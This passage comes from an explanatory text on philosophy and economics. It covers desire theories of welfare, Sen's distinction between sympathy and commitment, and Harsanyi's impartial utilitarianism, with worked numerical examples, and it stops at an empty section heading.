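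Parfit then imagines being an exile who will never have news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that isn't bad for him, because his desire for the child's life to go well isn't a desire about his own life. But suppose he worked hard to bring them up well, and their lives go badly because of his mistakes. Then he has failed at one of the things he most wanted to do, and his life has gone worse, although he will never know. Many parents would find it hard to accept that the child's death isn't bad for them, and would probably think it a greater misfortune for them than having chosen the wrong school.

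On Parfit's theory, distant people can affect Ruth's welfare through her projects. If her life's main work is restoring people's sight, and the hospital's director steals the money, her life has gone worse even if she never finds out. If she only hoped that people abroad would get their operations, the theft is bad for them but not for her.

Heathwood objects that both repairs leave out too much. Many fans want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves, and a win seems good for them. But the match isn't about them, and it could have taken place without them.

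### Being aware of it

Perhaps the fan differs from you because he watched the match and you never heard from the stranger. Another repair, then, is to say that getting what you want benefits you only if you are aware of it. Forrester thinks that restricting the theory to desires about one's own life misdiagnoses the problem. One reason to agree is that you could want the number of hairs on your own head to be prime. That desire is about you, but satisfying it would do you no more good than a prime number of atoms would.

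If the awareness requirement applies to frustrated desires as well as satisfied ones, the man with the dishonest partner suffers no harm as long as he doesn't find out. At most he misses the benefit of knowing that his partner is honest. But Parfit thinks being deceived is bad for him even if he never knows, and accounting for this was a large part of the desire theory's appeal.

Barrett also doubts that knowing about the stranger's recovery would make it a benefit to you. Suppose that for years you go on wanting him to recover, and someone tells you when he does. You'd be glad, and your gladness may be good for you. But a letter falsely reporting his recovery would make you just as glad, so it still isn't clear that the recovery itself has benefited you.

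The requirement doesn't help with Ruth's case. Even if the hospital sent her a photograph of every patient, Overvold's argument would still hold, because it was already about fully informed people.

*Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* proposes the more drastic step of measuring how good an event is for someone by the gratification it brings her over her life. Ruth's gift can then be a sacrifice, because nine more years of work may well deprive her of more gratification than the gift brings. But this is no longer a desire theory, and people who would refuse the experience machine for their own sake have a reason to reject it.

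### What someone who cared for her would want

On Darwall's account in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), what is good for Ruth is what anyone who cares for her should want for her, for her sake. Ruth's sister, thinking of the bad back and the nine extra years of work, wants her to keep the money. The patients matter too, but the sister isn't thinking about them when she asks what would be good for Ruth. She may still decide not to interfere, because she respects Ruth's right to act on her own values. Darwall treats this respect as a different attitude from care.

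The same distinction appears in people who care too little about themselves. A depressed man may agree that an evening with friends would be better for him than staying in bed, and then ask why that matters. He can ask this without contradicting himself, because he knows what would be good for him but doesn't value it.

The account may be circular, since caring for Ruth seems to involve wanting her life to go well. Darwall replies that care is a psychological state we can recognise without first defining it, much as we can see that someone is sad on a friend's behalf. I think, as most readers probably will, that Ruth's sister wants her to keep the money because poverty would be bad for her.

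On Darwall's account, poverty is bad for her because people who care for her should want her to avoid it, rather than the other way around. Darwall accepts this, though it seems strange at first.

The account also leaves many questions about welfare open. Suppose a novelist happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him and agree on all the other facts can still disagree about whether the belief is good for him. Darwall counts this in the account's favour, since it suggests that welfare is a matter of what we ought to want. An economist who hoped to infer people's welfare from their choices would find it less welcome.

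Barrett borrows the phrase "for her sake" to defend the desire theory. A father can want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own, and Barrett proposes that something is good for you to the extent that you want it for your own sake. You wanted the stranger to recover for his sake, so his recovery doesn't count towards your welfare, and neither do the operations count towards Ruth's. Barrett thinks that "for whose sake" is a basic fact about a desire, alongside what the desire is for and how strong it is, but the proposal would work just as well if that fact could be explained in other terms. The drawback is that choices often won't reveal for whose sake a person wants something. The father might pay the same $500 for a tutor in either case, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would give the prize the same utility.

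### Adding up desires over a whole life

Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, argues that Overvold's problem calls for no restriction. The mistake is in the third step, which assumes that the best life for a person is the one she prefers when she chooses. A desire theorist can instead add up how well each life would satisfy the desires the person would have during it.

Overvold's example is a father who gives up his life so that the insurance money will send his four sons to college. He prefers this shorter life, but the longer one would have contained more satisfaction, because he would have felt guilty for a time, got over it, and then mostly got what he wanted for decades.

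Here is how the sum might look for Ruth, if she has 20 years to live:

| Ruth's choice | Her wish for the operations | The next 20 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the money | +25 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 45 |
| Keeps the money | −25 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 75 |

She prefers to give, but keeping the money would make her 30 units better off. The gift is therefore a sacrifice, even though her wish for the patients counts in full. If keeping the savings made each year worth 3 units to her instead of 5, keeping them would total only 35. The gift would then be no sacrifice, although she would still be poorer.

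Parfit described a drawback of adding up desires. Suppose someone gives you an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. You wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and you always have one available. You would rather not be an addict, but the sum of your satisfied desires goes up every day, so the addiction counts as a benefit.

The sum also doesn't explain small sacrifices that don't make you worse off later. In an example from *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019), you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you're full and let your friend have it. You crave it all evening but wouldn't change your choice. At every moment you are getting what you most want, which is for your friend to have the slice, yet you seem to have gone without something.

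Heathwood's solution separates two senses of wanting. You can want something in the sense that you are disposed to act to get it, or in the sense that you find it genuinely appealing, and only the second kind of desire counts towards welfare. You find the pizza appealing but are merely disposed to give it away, and the addict may be disposed to take the drug without finding it appealing. This seems promising for both cases. But the stranger's recovery might appeal to you very much, so Parfit's original case remains a problem, and Heathwood grants in his guide to the appendix that philosophers still have no generally accepted solution to it.

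### "You'll be dead, so why should you care?"

Wishes about what happens after one's death raise the same questions more clearly, since nobody can expect to learn whether they come true. Someone says she would like to live forever, but if she can't, she hopes there will still be thinking beings after she is gone. Her friend asks why she should care, since she'll be dead.

The reply could mean that the future of thinking beings won't affect her once she is dead, which is true on most views. It could also mean that she has no reason to want anything for them now, but that doesn't follow. She can care while she is alive about what happens after her death, as a woman does when she takes out life insurance for her children knowing she won't be there when it pays out.

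Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks us to imagine that we will live out a normal life but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after we die. He admits that this involves guessing how we would react, but few of us would probably be indifferent. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might see much less point in going on. If so, things we will never experience matter to us.

One could answer that the distress we would feel now, on hearing about the asteroid, is what matters. Scheffler replies that we would have nothing to be distressed about if the destruction of the earth didn't matter to us. Butler's point about food and stones is similar.

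The two restricted theories disagree about whether such events can make the dead person's life go worse. On Overvold's theory they can't, because the person must exist at the time, but Parfit thinks they can. Suppose the exile's children fail because of his mistakes, but only after he has died. Parfit argues that if their failure would have been bad for him while he was alive and unaware of it, it is also bad for him after his death, because the only difference is that he will never find out.

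That argument will persuade only people who already think that ignorance makes no difference. It also raises what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* calls the timing puzzle. On a common account, an event harms someone if her life as a whole is worse than it would have been without the event. If the exile's life is worth 60 with his children's failure and 80 without it, the failure makes his life worse by 20. But it is hard to say when he suffered this loss, since he felt no loss while he was alive and no longer existed when they failed.

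People sometimes cite wills as evidence that we can benefit the dead. Richard Brandt, whose earlier definition of welfare Overvold criticized, gives a simpler explanation in Miller and Williams's collection. The law follows a dead person's wishes because living people value control over what will happen to their property, which can be true even if the dead are no better off.

### Two numbers for Ruth

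Suppose Ruth had kept her savings while she lived and left them to the hospital in her will. We would have to include the patients in her utility function to predict this bequest. Whether their operations made her life go better would depend on which of these theories of welfare is right, and we could not learn that from the will.

The same goes for the gift Ruth actually made. It raised her utility by 20 units and lowered her welfare by 30. If an economist uses the first number to measure how well her life is going, he will count her sacrifice as a gain. If he uses the second to predict what she will do, he will wrongly expect her to keep the money. So one number can't both predict Ruth's choices and measure how well her life goes. A few philosophers would keep the single number and deny that she lost anything, but Barrett reports that most cannot accept this.

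For someone who cared only about her own life, the two numbers might rank every option in the same order, and confusing them would do little harm. For people who care about others, the rankings differ. This matters when a government adds up what its citizens stand to gain from a policy such as foreign aid, because it would have to decide whether Ruth's wishes for the patients count as a benefit to Ruth.

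## Sen on opposing torture: can concern for others lie outside the utility function?

Economists have often written as if nobody would make a gift like Ruth's, which raised her utility but lowered her welfare. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent, although he thought this was approximately true only in war and trade. In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) asked why Edgeworth would build on a premise he believed to be false, and why later economists had kept it.

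Sen compares two people who know that others are being tortured. The knowledge makes one of them ill. The other feels no worse off, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it. Sen calls the first person's concern sympathy, meaning that what happens to others directly affects one's own welfare. The second person shows commitment, which is acting for others, or on a principle, for reasons other than one's own welfare.

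### Clara and Hugh

Let's call the person who feels ill Clara and the other one Hugh. Suppose either could stop the torture by spending a month of evenings translating prisoners' testimony, which would lower the translator's welfare by 4 units. Knowing that the torture continues lowers Clara's welfare by 10 units and Hugh's by none. With no torture and no translating, each would have a welfare of 50.

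| | Welfare if they do nothing | Welfare if they stop the torture |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 40 | 46 |
| Hugh | 50 | 46 |

Clara gains 6 units by helping, and Hugh loses 4. Both help, and the prisoners couldn't tell the difference.

Sen writes that one can argue that action from sympathy is "in an important sense egoistic", because a person who is pleased by others' pleasure and pained by their pain helps herself by helping them. Clara's case illustrates the point, though the description sounds unkind to her, since she is giving up her evenings too. Suppose she could stop reading the news, at a cost of 1 unit, and would soon forget about the prisoners. That would leave her at 49, which is better than 46. If she wants only relief from her own distress, she should stop reading the news, whereas Hugh has no such reason to stop.

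Clara may want more than relief. Sen adds in a parenthesis that someone can feel sympathy without acting because of it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, builds a definition from that remark. An action is based on sympathy if it raises both another person's welfare and the agent's own, and the agent wouldn't do it without the prospect of their own gain. If Clara would go on translating after her stomach had settled, her action isn't based on sympathy by this definition, even if she feels ill now.

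Peacock also argues that sympathy in Sen's sense is primarily a feeling and need not lead to action. If somebody else rescues the prisoners, Clara feels better without having done anything. On Peacock's reading, the feeling also has to come from knowledge. A false report that the prisoners are free would relieve Clara just as much, but her relief wouldn't be sympathy, because sympathy connects one person's welfare with another's, and the prisoners' welfare hasn't changed. By the same standard, the pleasure you get from the pill that makes you believe your dying friend has recovered isn't sympathetic.

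That is a strict reading of a few words, and it makes little difference to predictions, since people act on false beliefs just as they do on true ones. But it shows how little sympathy can do for people far away. Sympathy depends on news, and Nora gets none from the village, so she has no sympathy to act on.

Uncertainty further weakens the explanation from sympathy. Sen says that uncertainty doesn't affect the concept of sympathy, and Peacock replies that this is true of the feeling but not of the actions it leads to. Suppose the testimony has only one chance in ten of stopping the torture. Clara can then expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of relief from work that lowers her well-being by 4, so relief alone would no longer be enough reason for her to do it. Much of the help people give to distant strangers has uncertain results, and the giver may never hear about them. If people give it anyway, sympathy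 in this sense probably isn't the whole reason.

### Two boys and two apples

Sen illustrates the difference with a story about two boys, whom we can call Alan and Bill, who find a large apple and a small one. Alan tells Bill to choose, and Bill immediately takes the large one. Alan is upset and says this was grossly unfair. Bill asks which apple Alan would have taken if he had chosen first. Alan says he would, of course, have taken the small one. Bill then can't see why Alan is complaining, since that's the apple he got.

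Bill seems to have won the argument. Sen points out that Alan would have lost nothing if he had meant to take the small apple out of sympathy, because he could still enjoy seeing Bill eat the large one. Alan's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of politeness, while wanting the large one, and that he expected Bill to be polite too.

A little arithmetic supports Sen. Suppose the large apple gives 10 units of pleasure to whichever boy eats it and the small one gives 6, and that Alan gets *s* units of pleasure from each unit of Bill's. Alan then gets 6 + 10*s* if he takes the small apple and 10 + 6*s* if he takes the large one. The small apple is better for him only if *s* is greater than 1, that is, if he enjoys Bill's pleasure more than his own. Few boys do, but many learn to leave the large apple for somebody else.

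The story is weaker evidence about Alan himself. He may have said "you choose" because he expected Bill to be polite and leave him the large apple, and then lied about what he would have done. In that case he was only disappointed. The economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the example shows commitment at all. In an earlier paper, *Sen's Apples*, Peacock answers Brennan by treating the story as an example of one type of commitment, namely following a social norm.

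Everyday honesty is probably better evidence. If a town charges people for street lamps according to how much they say they value them, each person gains by understating the amount, so economists have designed schemes that reward honest answers. Sen doubts that people need so much incentive to be honest. He imagines a world in which people are honest only when rewarded. A stranger asks you the way to the railway station. You point to the post office and ask him to post a letter for you on his way. He agrees, intending to open it and check for valuables.

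Sen thinks commitment matters only in some parts of economics. It rarely affects which groceries people buy, apart from occasional boycotts, such as the one of South African avocados in the 1970s. It matters more for things people share, such as roads and parks.

### Does Hugh act against his preferences?

Sen first defines commitment as choosing an act that the person believes will give them less welfare than another available act. Because the definition depends on what the person believes, it excludes people who harm themselves by mistake. If the results are uncertain, the comparison is between expected welfare. Hugh and Ruth both fit the definition.

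This definition leaves out people who benefit from doing their duty. Suppose Hugh has promised to do the translating, and breaking his promise would cause him 7 units of remorse. Since the work would make him only 4 units worse off, keeping the promise is now the best thing for him. Sen therefore adds a wider definition, under which Hugh acts from commitment if he would still have kept his promise had it not been best for him, say because he was about to forget making it. Sen admits that this can be hard to find out, even about oneself. Peacock concludes that we should define commitment by the agent's reason, since an act of commitment may leave the agent better off, worse off or unchanged.

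Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare." He also says that it involves counter-preferential choice, which sounds as if Hugh does something he would rather not do. The philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees, because he defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including pleasure, duties and other people's interests. Hugh thought about his evenings and about the prisoners, and he ranked helping above not helping. Under this definition, he prefers to help, and his commitment helped determine that ranking.

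The formula for Nora's concern can also describe Hugh, whose utility function includes his concern for the prisoners as something separate from his own welfare. His welfare, w₀, falls by 4 if he helps. Suppose that ending the torture would raise the prisoners' welfare by 1,000 units in total, and that he gives each prisoner a concern weight of 0.05. Success then adds 50 to his utility. Even a one-in-ten chance of success adds 5 to his expected utility, which is more than the 4 he loses, so he would do the work in cases where relief alone wouldn't move Clara to do it.

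Sen and Hausman disagree less than they seem to. Sen has no strong opinion about the correct use of "preference". He objects, as Broome does about "utility", that economists use the same word both for what a person chooses and for what makes that person better off. Hausman's usage avoids this problem, as long as nobody treats Hugh's ranking as a measure of how well his life is going.

But it has a drawback. If we know only that Clara and Hugh both prefer helping to doing nothing, we can't tell which of them would rather cancel the newspaper. We could tell from a ranking of every possible option, but nobody has one to look at. We have to guess how they would rank options they haven't faced, and for that we need to know their reasons.

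### One ranking with too many jobs

Sen complains that economists give a person a single preference ranking and expect it to show what is in his interest, how well off he is, what he thinks should be done and what he will do. He argues that someone whose choices were consistent but who had no use for these distinctions would be rational in a narrow sense but also a bit of a fool, which is why the essay is called "Rational Fools".

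Sen proposed keeping several rankings for each person and then ranking the rankings. For example, Martin, who is less steadfast than Hugh, has three ways to spend a free Saturday.

| Martin's rankings | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he enjoys | Football match | Visiting his aunt | Writing letters for prisoners |
| What he chooses | Visiting his aunt | Football match | Writing letters for prisoners |
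| What he thinks he should do | Writing letters for prisoners | Visiting his aunt | Football match |

Martin could conclude from a moral theory with only one ranking that he ought to be writing letters and isn't. If he ranks the rankings, he can add that he would most like to choose by the bottom row, but that choosing by the middle row is still better than choosing by the top one. So he has fallen short of his own standard but done better than a man who only follows his enjoyment. John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one personal and one impartial, but Sen's scheme allows any number of them and lets a person compare them.

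Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, calls such a meta-ranking a person's "preference over preferences". Osmani thinks acting on it would be more rational than acting on whatever preferences a person happens to have, because it requires him to ask whether he wants to have those preferences.

It is less clear whether a meta-ranking helps us predict anything. Martin may wish for years that he cared more about prisoners than about football, and still never write a letter. To predict what he will do next Saturday, we need the ranking he chooses by, and Hausman can reserve the word "preference" for that ranking. But the meta-ranking might explain some behavior that would otherwise look odd. For example, Martin might ask a friend to collect a finished letter from him every Saturday at noon, even though this makes it harder for him to do what he currently prefers.

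### Lending a ladder

Nothing so far requires a concern that a utility function can't hold. Sen's later work tries to supply one. It separates three assumptions that economists tend to run together when they call people self-interested. Osmani sets them out, and each of them corresponds to something in Nora's formula:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare, w₀, depends only on her own consumption and other features of her own life.
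- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise w₀, so all her concern weights are 0.
- Self-goal choice: she always does what best serves her own goals, whatever they are.

The economist Gary Becker brought altruism into economic models by dropping the assumption of self-centred welfare and keeping the other two. Clara fits such a model, but Hugh doesn't, because his goals include the prisoners' welfare as well as his own. We can still describe him as doing what best serves his goals.

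Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, also rejects self-goal choice. A person can follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even unselfish ones. Because she lives in a society, she may have reason to consider what other people are trying to do.

For example, a neighbour asks Tom for his ladder so that she can paint her fence orange. Tom will see the fence from his kitchen every morning. He would rather she left it alone, he doesn't believe the orange will make her any happier, and he owes her no favours. But he lends her the ladder because it's her fence. On Sen's view, Tom can help her pursue her goal without adopting it as his own.

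The philosopher Philip Pettit agrees that people have goals other than their own welfare but doubts that anyone can act without pursuing a goal of their own. If Tom lends the ladder on purpose, he must be trying to achieve something, such as being a good neighbour. In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd uses Pettit's distinction between commitments that modify a person's goals and commitments that displace them, and sees a dilemma for the displacing kind. Either Tom's motive comes from outside him, and lending the ladder isn't really his own action, or it comes from inside him and is one of his goals.

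Cudd responds that some commitments regulate what people do without ever becoming conscious and explicit. Tom may never have thought about a rule that people can do as they like with their own fences, but he still holds it, and it limits what he is willing to do for the sake of his view. Someone who agrees with Pettit could reply that an unspoken goal still counts as a goal.

Sen takes a more dramatic example from Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*. Richard Dudgeon is prepared to hang in place of another man, whose wife thinks Dudgeon is acting out of sympathy for her husband or love for her. Dudgeon denies both. He says he had no motive and no interest, but he could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's into it.

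Pettit could say that Dudgeon's goal was to save the other man from hanging. But if a "goal" is whatever a person acts on, then everyone acts on their own goals by definition. Pettit presumably means something stronger, that we can't make sense of an action unless the agent is trying to bring something about.

One way to tell a rule from a goal is to ask what the person would do if breaking the rule once would serve the goal better. If Dudgeon's goal is for as few innocent people to hang as possible, he should send one innocent man to the gallows when that would save two others. If he refuses, he seems to be following a rule about what he himself does. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. Dudgeon is still trying to do something, so this doesn't refute Pettit, but he isn't trying to bring about a state of the world by whatever means work best.

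### A function for any behaviour

A modeller can still write a utility function for Dudgeon just by including a large penalty for outcomes in which Dudgeon sends somebody to the gallows. A modeller who can describe outcomes freely can do this for almost any behaviour, including Nora's circular choices between the well and the coat.

In the theory of revealed preference, choosing one thing over another reveals that you prefer it, and economists give it the higher utility. The theory then explains your behaviour by preferences that it has defined by that same behaviour. Sen points out that, as long as your choices are consistent, you will seem to maximise your own utility whether you are an egoist, "a raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant. He notes that Butler had already argued against making everyone selfish by definition in this way.

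The theory has some content, because it rules out inconsistent choices. But inconsistency is hard to detect. Someone who orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday may like variety or may have changed her mind about fish. Sen says a poll of economists would find some who think nothing could falsify the theory, some who think it is falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some who think it is obviously false.

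One of Sen's examples, which Cudd discusses, is a guest who won't take the last mango. He takes a mango from a basket with two mangoes and some apples, but an apple if there is only one mango. His preferences seem inconsistent. We can make them consistent by saying that a mango is worth 10 to him, an apple 6, and taking the last of anything −7. The last mango is then worth 3, so he takes an apple.

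This is a good use of a utility function. The penalty for greed belongs to what Sen calls a "comprehensive outcome", an outcome described together with the way it came about. The function also predicts choices we haven't seen. The guest should leave the last pear if an apple is nearly as good. If he is so hungry that a mango is worth 30 to him and an apple 20, he should take the last mango, since 30 − 7 is more than 20. If he leaves it, the model is wrong.

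Suppose Grace always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered slices of 100, 80 and 60 grams, she takes the 80. If somebody has already eaten the 100-gram slice, she takes the 60. No fixed utilities for the three slices can produce these choices, because the 80-gram slice would have to be worth more than the 60-gram slice in the first case and less in the second.

A modeller can get around this by giving each slice a separate utility for each plate it might be on. The slice Grace takes from a plate gets a 1 and the others get a 0, so she always maximises her utility. But *n* slices of different sizes make 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 plates with at least two slices, which is 26 plates for five slices and 1,013 for ten. Anyone who has heard Grace's rule can predict what she will take from every plate, but the modeller has to watch her choose from each one before he can fill in its utilities. With ten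 slices, he could watch her choose from 1,012 plates and still be unable to predict her choice from the last.

The modeller could use the rule too, and give a 1 to the second-largest slice on every plate. His predictions would then be right, but they would come entirely from the rule. We couldn't use the 1s and 0s to predict, for instance, whether Grace would break her rule if the second-largest slice were stale. We could find out and add a number for staleness, and if that number also fitted her other choices, the function would start to be useful.

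Any behaviour maximises some function, and Sen can accept this without weakening his argument. Even a falling stone maximises a function that assigns a 1 to wherever it lands. Similarly, a function that assigns a 1 to every donation Nora makes fits her behaviour perfectly, but we can't tell from it whether the villagers' water has anything to do with why she gives.

### What decent people do

Some people who help strangers don't think of the strangers as part of their utility function. Edwin gives $300 a year to people he will never meet, and says he does it because decent people do. He doesn't object to using utility functions to make or predict decisions, but he doesn't find it any truer or more useful to say that his own contains terms for strangers. He also suspects that he is fooling himself a little, and that he gives partly because his friends would think less of him if he didn't.

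This resembles the account of commitment in *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality*, which applies Sen's ideas to philanthropy. In that account, a committed person follows a social rule because she regards it as inviolable, whatever the effect on her own welfare.

If Edwin is right about himself, a function with a concern weight for every stranger will predict his giving badly, just as it would if Nora gave only to keep a promise to her mother. Suppose his charity finds a way to help twice as many people with each dollar. A donation is then worth twice as much to him under that function, so we would expect him to give more. But he still gives $300, because that is about what decent people give. When his friends raise their donations to $500, he raises his too, although the strangers are no needier than before. We would need experiments to find out how many real donors are like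 him.

But the strangers may still matter to Edwin indirectly. He presumably thinks that decent people give $300 a year to charity, rather than burn it, because charity does some good. Suppose he learns that his donations have never helped anyone. If he switches to another charity, the strangers' welfare evidently affects what he counts as decent, and a utility function that left out their welfare would have missed this. If he doesn't mind and keeps paying, it's hard to see that he is concerned about them at all.

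A rule can also favour some people at the expense of others. At the end of *Rational Fools*, Sen points out that many commitments are to groups between oneself and everybody, such as a class or a community, and that giving up the assumption of egoism doesn't make human beings "excessively noble". Cudd adds that the cause a loyal group member makes sacrifices for may not be good. A soldier might torture prisoners out of loyalty to his unit, even though he finds torture revolting and will sleep badly for months. He accepts a loss of welfare for the sake of a principle, so by Sen's definition he acts from commitment, just as Hugh does. The prisoners would be far better off with Clara, even if she only wants to stop feeling ill.

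## Harsanyi's two rankings: personal preferences and impartial ones

The soldier who tortures prisoners out of loyalty to his unit might think again if he had an equal chance of being one of the prisoners. The economist John Harsanyi built a theory of moral judgement on this idea. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he describes a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is rich now and would probably be a badly paid official under socialism. His preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. It would become one if he chose between the two systems as though he were equally likely to occupy any social position in whichever he chose.

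Harsanyi gives each person two rankings. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour, and in most people they give more weight to family and friends than to strangers. Impartial preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, including the person's own. A millionaire can form impartial preferences without forgetting that he is rich, as long as he tries his best to disregard it.

### Three people and a river

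Ines grows fruit beside a river. Her brother Paul works in a packing plant nearby, and Marta, whom Ines has never met, farms a dry plot downstream. The government can keep the current water rules or share the water more evenly. Ines gives Paul's welfare a concern weight of 0.5 and Marta's 0.1.

| | Keep the rules | Share the water |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's welfare | 9 | 7 |
| Paul's welfare | 6 | 5 |
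| Marta's welfare | 3 | 9 |
| Ines's personal ranking | 9 + 3 + 0.3 = 12.3 | 7 + 2.5 + 0.9 = 10.4 |
| Equal chance of being each person | 18/3 = 6 | 21/3 = 7 |

Ines will vote to keep the rules, although she cares a little about Marta. She would vote the other way only if she gave Marta a weight above about 0.42. But if she had a one-in-three chance of being each of the three people, she would rather share the water.

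The last row is an ordinary expected utility. If someone has an equal chance of occupying any of *n* positions worth U₁ to Uₙ, her expected utility is their average, (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/*n*. So a person who follows expected utility theory and disregards who she is will rank policies by average utility. If the number of people stays the same, ranking by total utility gives the same result.

The example uses welfare for simplicity. Harsanyi instead averages utilities that represent people's informed preferences, those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. He leaves out antisocial preferences. If Ines's informed preferences include concern for her brother Paul, he could count twice, once through his own preferences and again through hers.

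The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar device, the "veil of ignorance", but argued that people behind it would choose whatever is best for the worst-off. If a third policy left all three people at 6, Rawls's rule would favour it over sharing the water, which leaves Paul at 5, while Harsanyi's would favour sharing the water because the average is higher, at 7. Harsanyi thought it highly irrational to consider only the worst position one might end up in. The comparison is loose, since Rawls applied his rule to basic goods such as income and liberties, not to welfare.

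### Being Marta

To fill in the last row, Ines must imagine having Marta's tastes and upbringing as well as her farm. Someone who hates fish shouldn't judge a fish lover's dinner by her own disgust. Harsanyi points out that we make these comparisons between people all the time because we have to. If a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, somebody must decide who needs it most.

These comparisons rest on what Harsanyi calls the similarity postulate, that people react in much the same way once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on. Nobody can test this, because nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Harsanyi replies that we need the same assumption to believe that other people aren't mindless robots, so it would be illogical to reject it when we compare their feelings. That seems a bit hasty, since Ines can be certain that Marta suffers in a drought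 and still have no idea whether a wet year is worth 9 or 4.5 to Marta.

If we halve Marta's numbers, they represent her choices just as well as before, but the two policies now tie at 16.5 in total. We would have to double her weight to restore the original result, so giving everybody equal weight means little until we have a common unit. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, describe an objection of this kind that Sen made to Harsanyi's theory.

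*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* criticises Harsanyi for relying on empathy to rank whole lives. This reliance is awkward because as Ines takes on more of Marta's point of view, she keeps less of her own from which to compare their lives.

### Where the addition comes from

Harsanyi had a second argument, first published in 1955, that needs no imaginary observer. It has three premises:

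- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The impartial ranking satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, they rank equally. If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A ranks higher. (Economists call this a Pareto principle.)

It follows that a social welfare function of this form represents the impartial ranking:

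W = b₁U₁ + b₂U₂ + … + bₙUₙ

Each U is one person's utility, and each b is a positive weight. If the ranking must also treat everybody alike, the weights are equal, and W ranks policies as the equal-chance observer does. This is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. It is surprising because the premises include nothing about adding utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain the proof. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana is worth 1 to each of them and a coconut 0. An apple is worth 0.6 to Ann because she likes it exactly as much as a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut. A strawberry is worth 0.5 to Bob. On the moral scale, two coconuts count as 0 and two bananas as 1, and we assume that one banana and one coconut count as 0.5, whoever gets the banana. How good is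 it to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

1. Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Ann would be just as happy with her 60 percent chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By the Pareto principle the two arrangements are equally good, so the apple and coconut are worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
2. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob are worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
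3. Now toss a coin. We could give both of them the fruit they like on heads and coconuts on tails. Or we could give Ann her apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut on tails. Each of them has the same half chance of a good fruit under both schemes, so neither minds which we use, and the schemes are equally good.
4. The second scheme is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.25. The first is worth half of the value we are looking for, since two coconuts count as 0. That value must therefore be 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55.

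When we average over the two sides of a coin, we add the utilities of the two outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Pareto principle then extends this addition from chances to people.

Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself should object to the third step. Under the first scheme Ann and Bob are lucky or unlucky together, while under the second one of them always gets a coconut and the other gets a better fruit. They may not mind this inequality before the toss, but it could still make the second scheme worse. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject this use of the Pareto principle.

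### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that even if we grant every premise of the theorem, its utilities represent how people rank lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with two outcomes. In the first, two people have 5 units of welfare each, and in the second, one person has 10 and the other has none. A utilitarian who adds up welfare is indifferent between them. But suppose the utility of any level of welfare is its square root, as it might be for cautious people who would rather have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing. The equal outcome then has a total utility of about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2. The theorem would then support giving priority to the worse off, a rival to utilitarianism. The theorem ties the right attitude to risk to the right attitude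 to inequality, but it doesn't determine either.

Harsanyi replied that we can learn from people's gambles how much things matter to them. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, perhaps because he needs a deposit for a car, the prize must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as the $5, although it is only two hundred times as much money. Similarly, someone who risks her life to get a university education must want it very badly. But the man may simply enjoy lotteries, and a more nervous neighbour who wants a car just as much might not take the bet. Ng (1999) defends Harsanyi more directly by arguing that the utility inferred from gambles is the same as the subjective utility we need for comparing people.

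I think Greaves gives a more interesting defence, which is that welfare may have had no definite scale that the gamble-based numbers could fail to match. Greaves compares welfare to the size of boxes, an analogy that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat. We can often tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could mean twice the height, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. "Twice as well off" may have been just as vague before anyone used lotteries to define it. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose a scale, and Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup".

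Other scales also depend on assumptions. For instance, we could ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but that assumes a life's value is the sum of its years' values. Someone who feels sure that 10 and 0 contain exactly as much welfare as 5 and 5 must already have some scale in mind, and probably won't accept that the question is only about words.

This dispute makes little difference to Marta. If we add the square roots of the three people's welfare, sharing the water still gives the higher total, about 7.9 compared with 7.2. Her welfare counts the same as Ines's in either sum.

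### One function, two functions or a mere judgement

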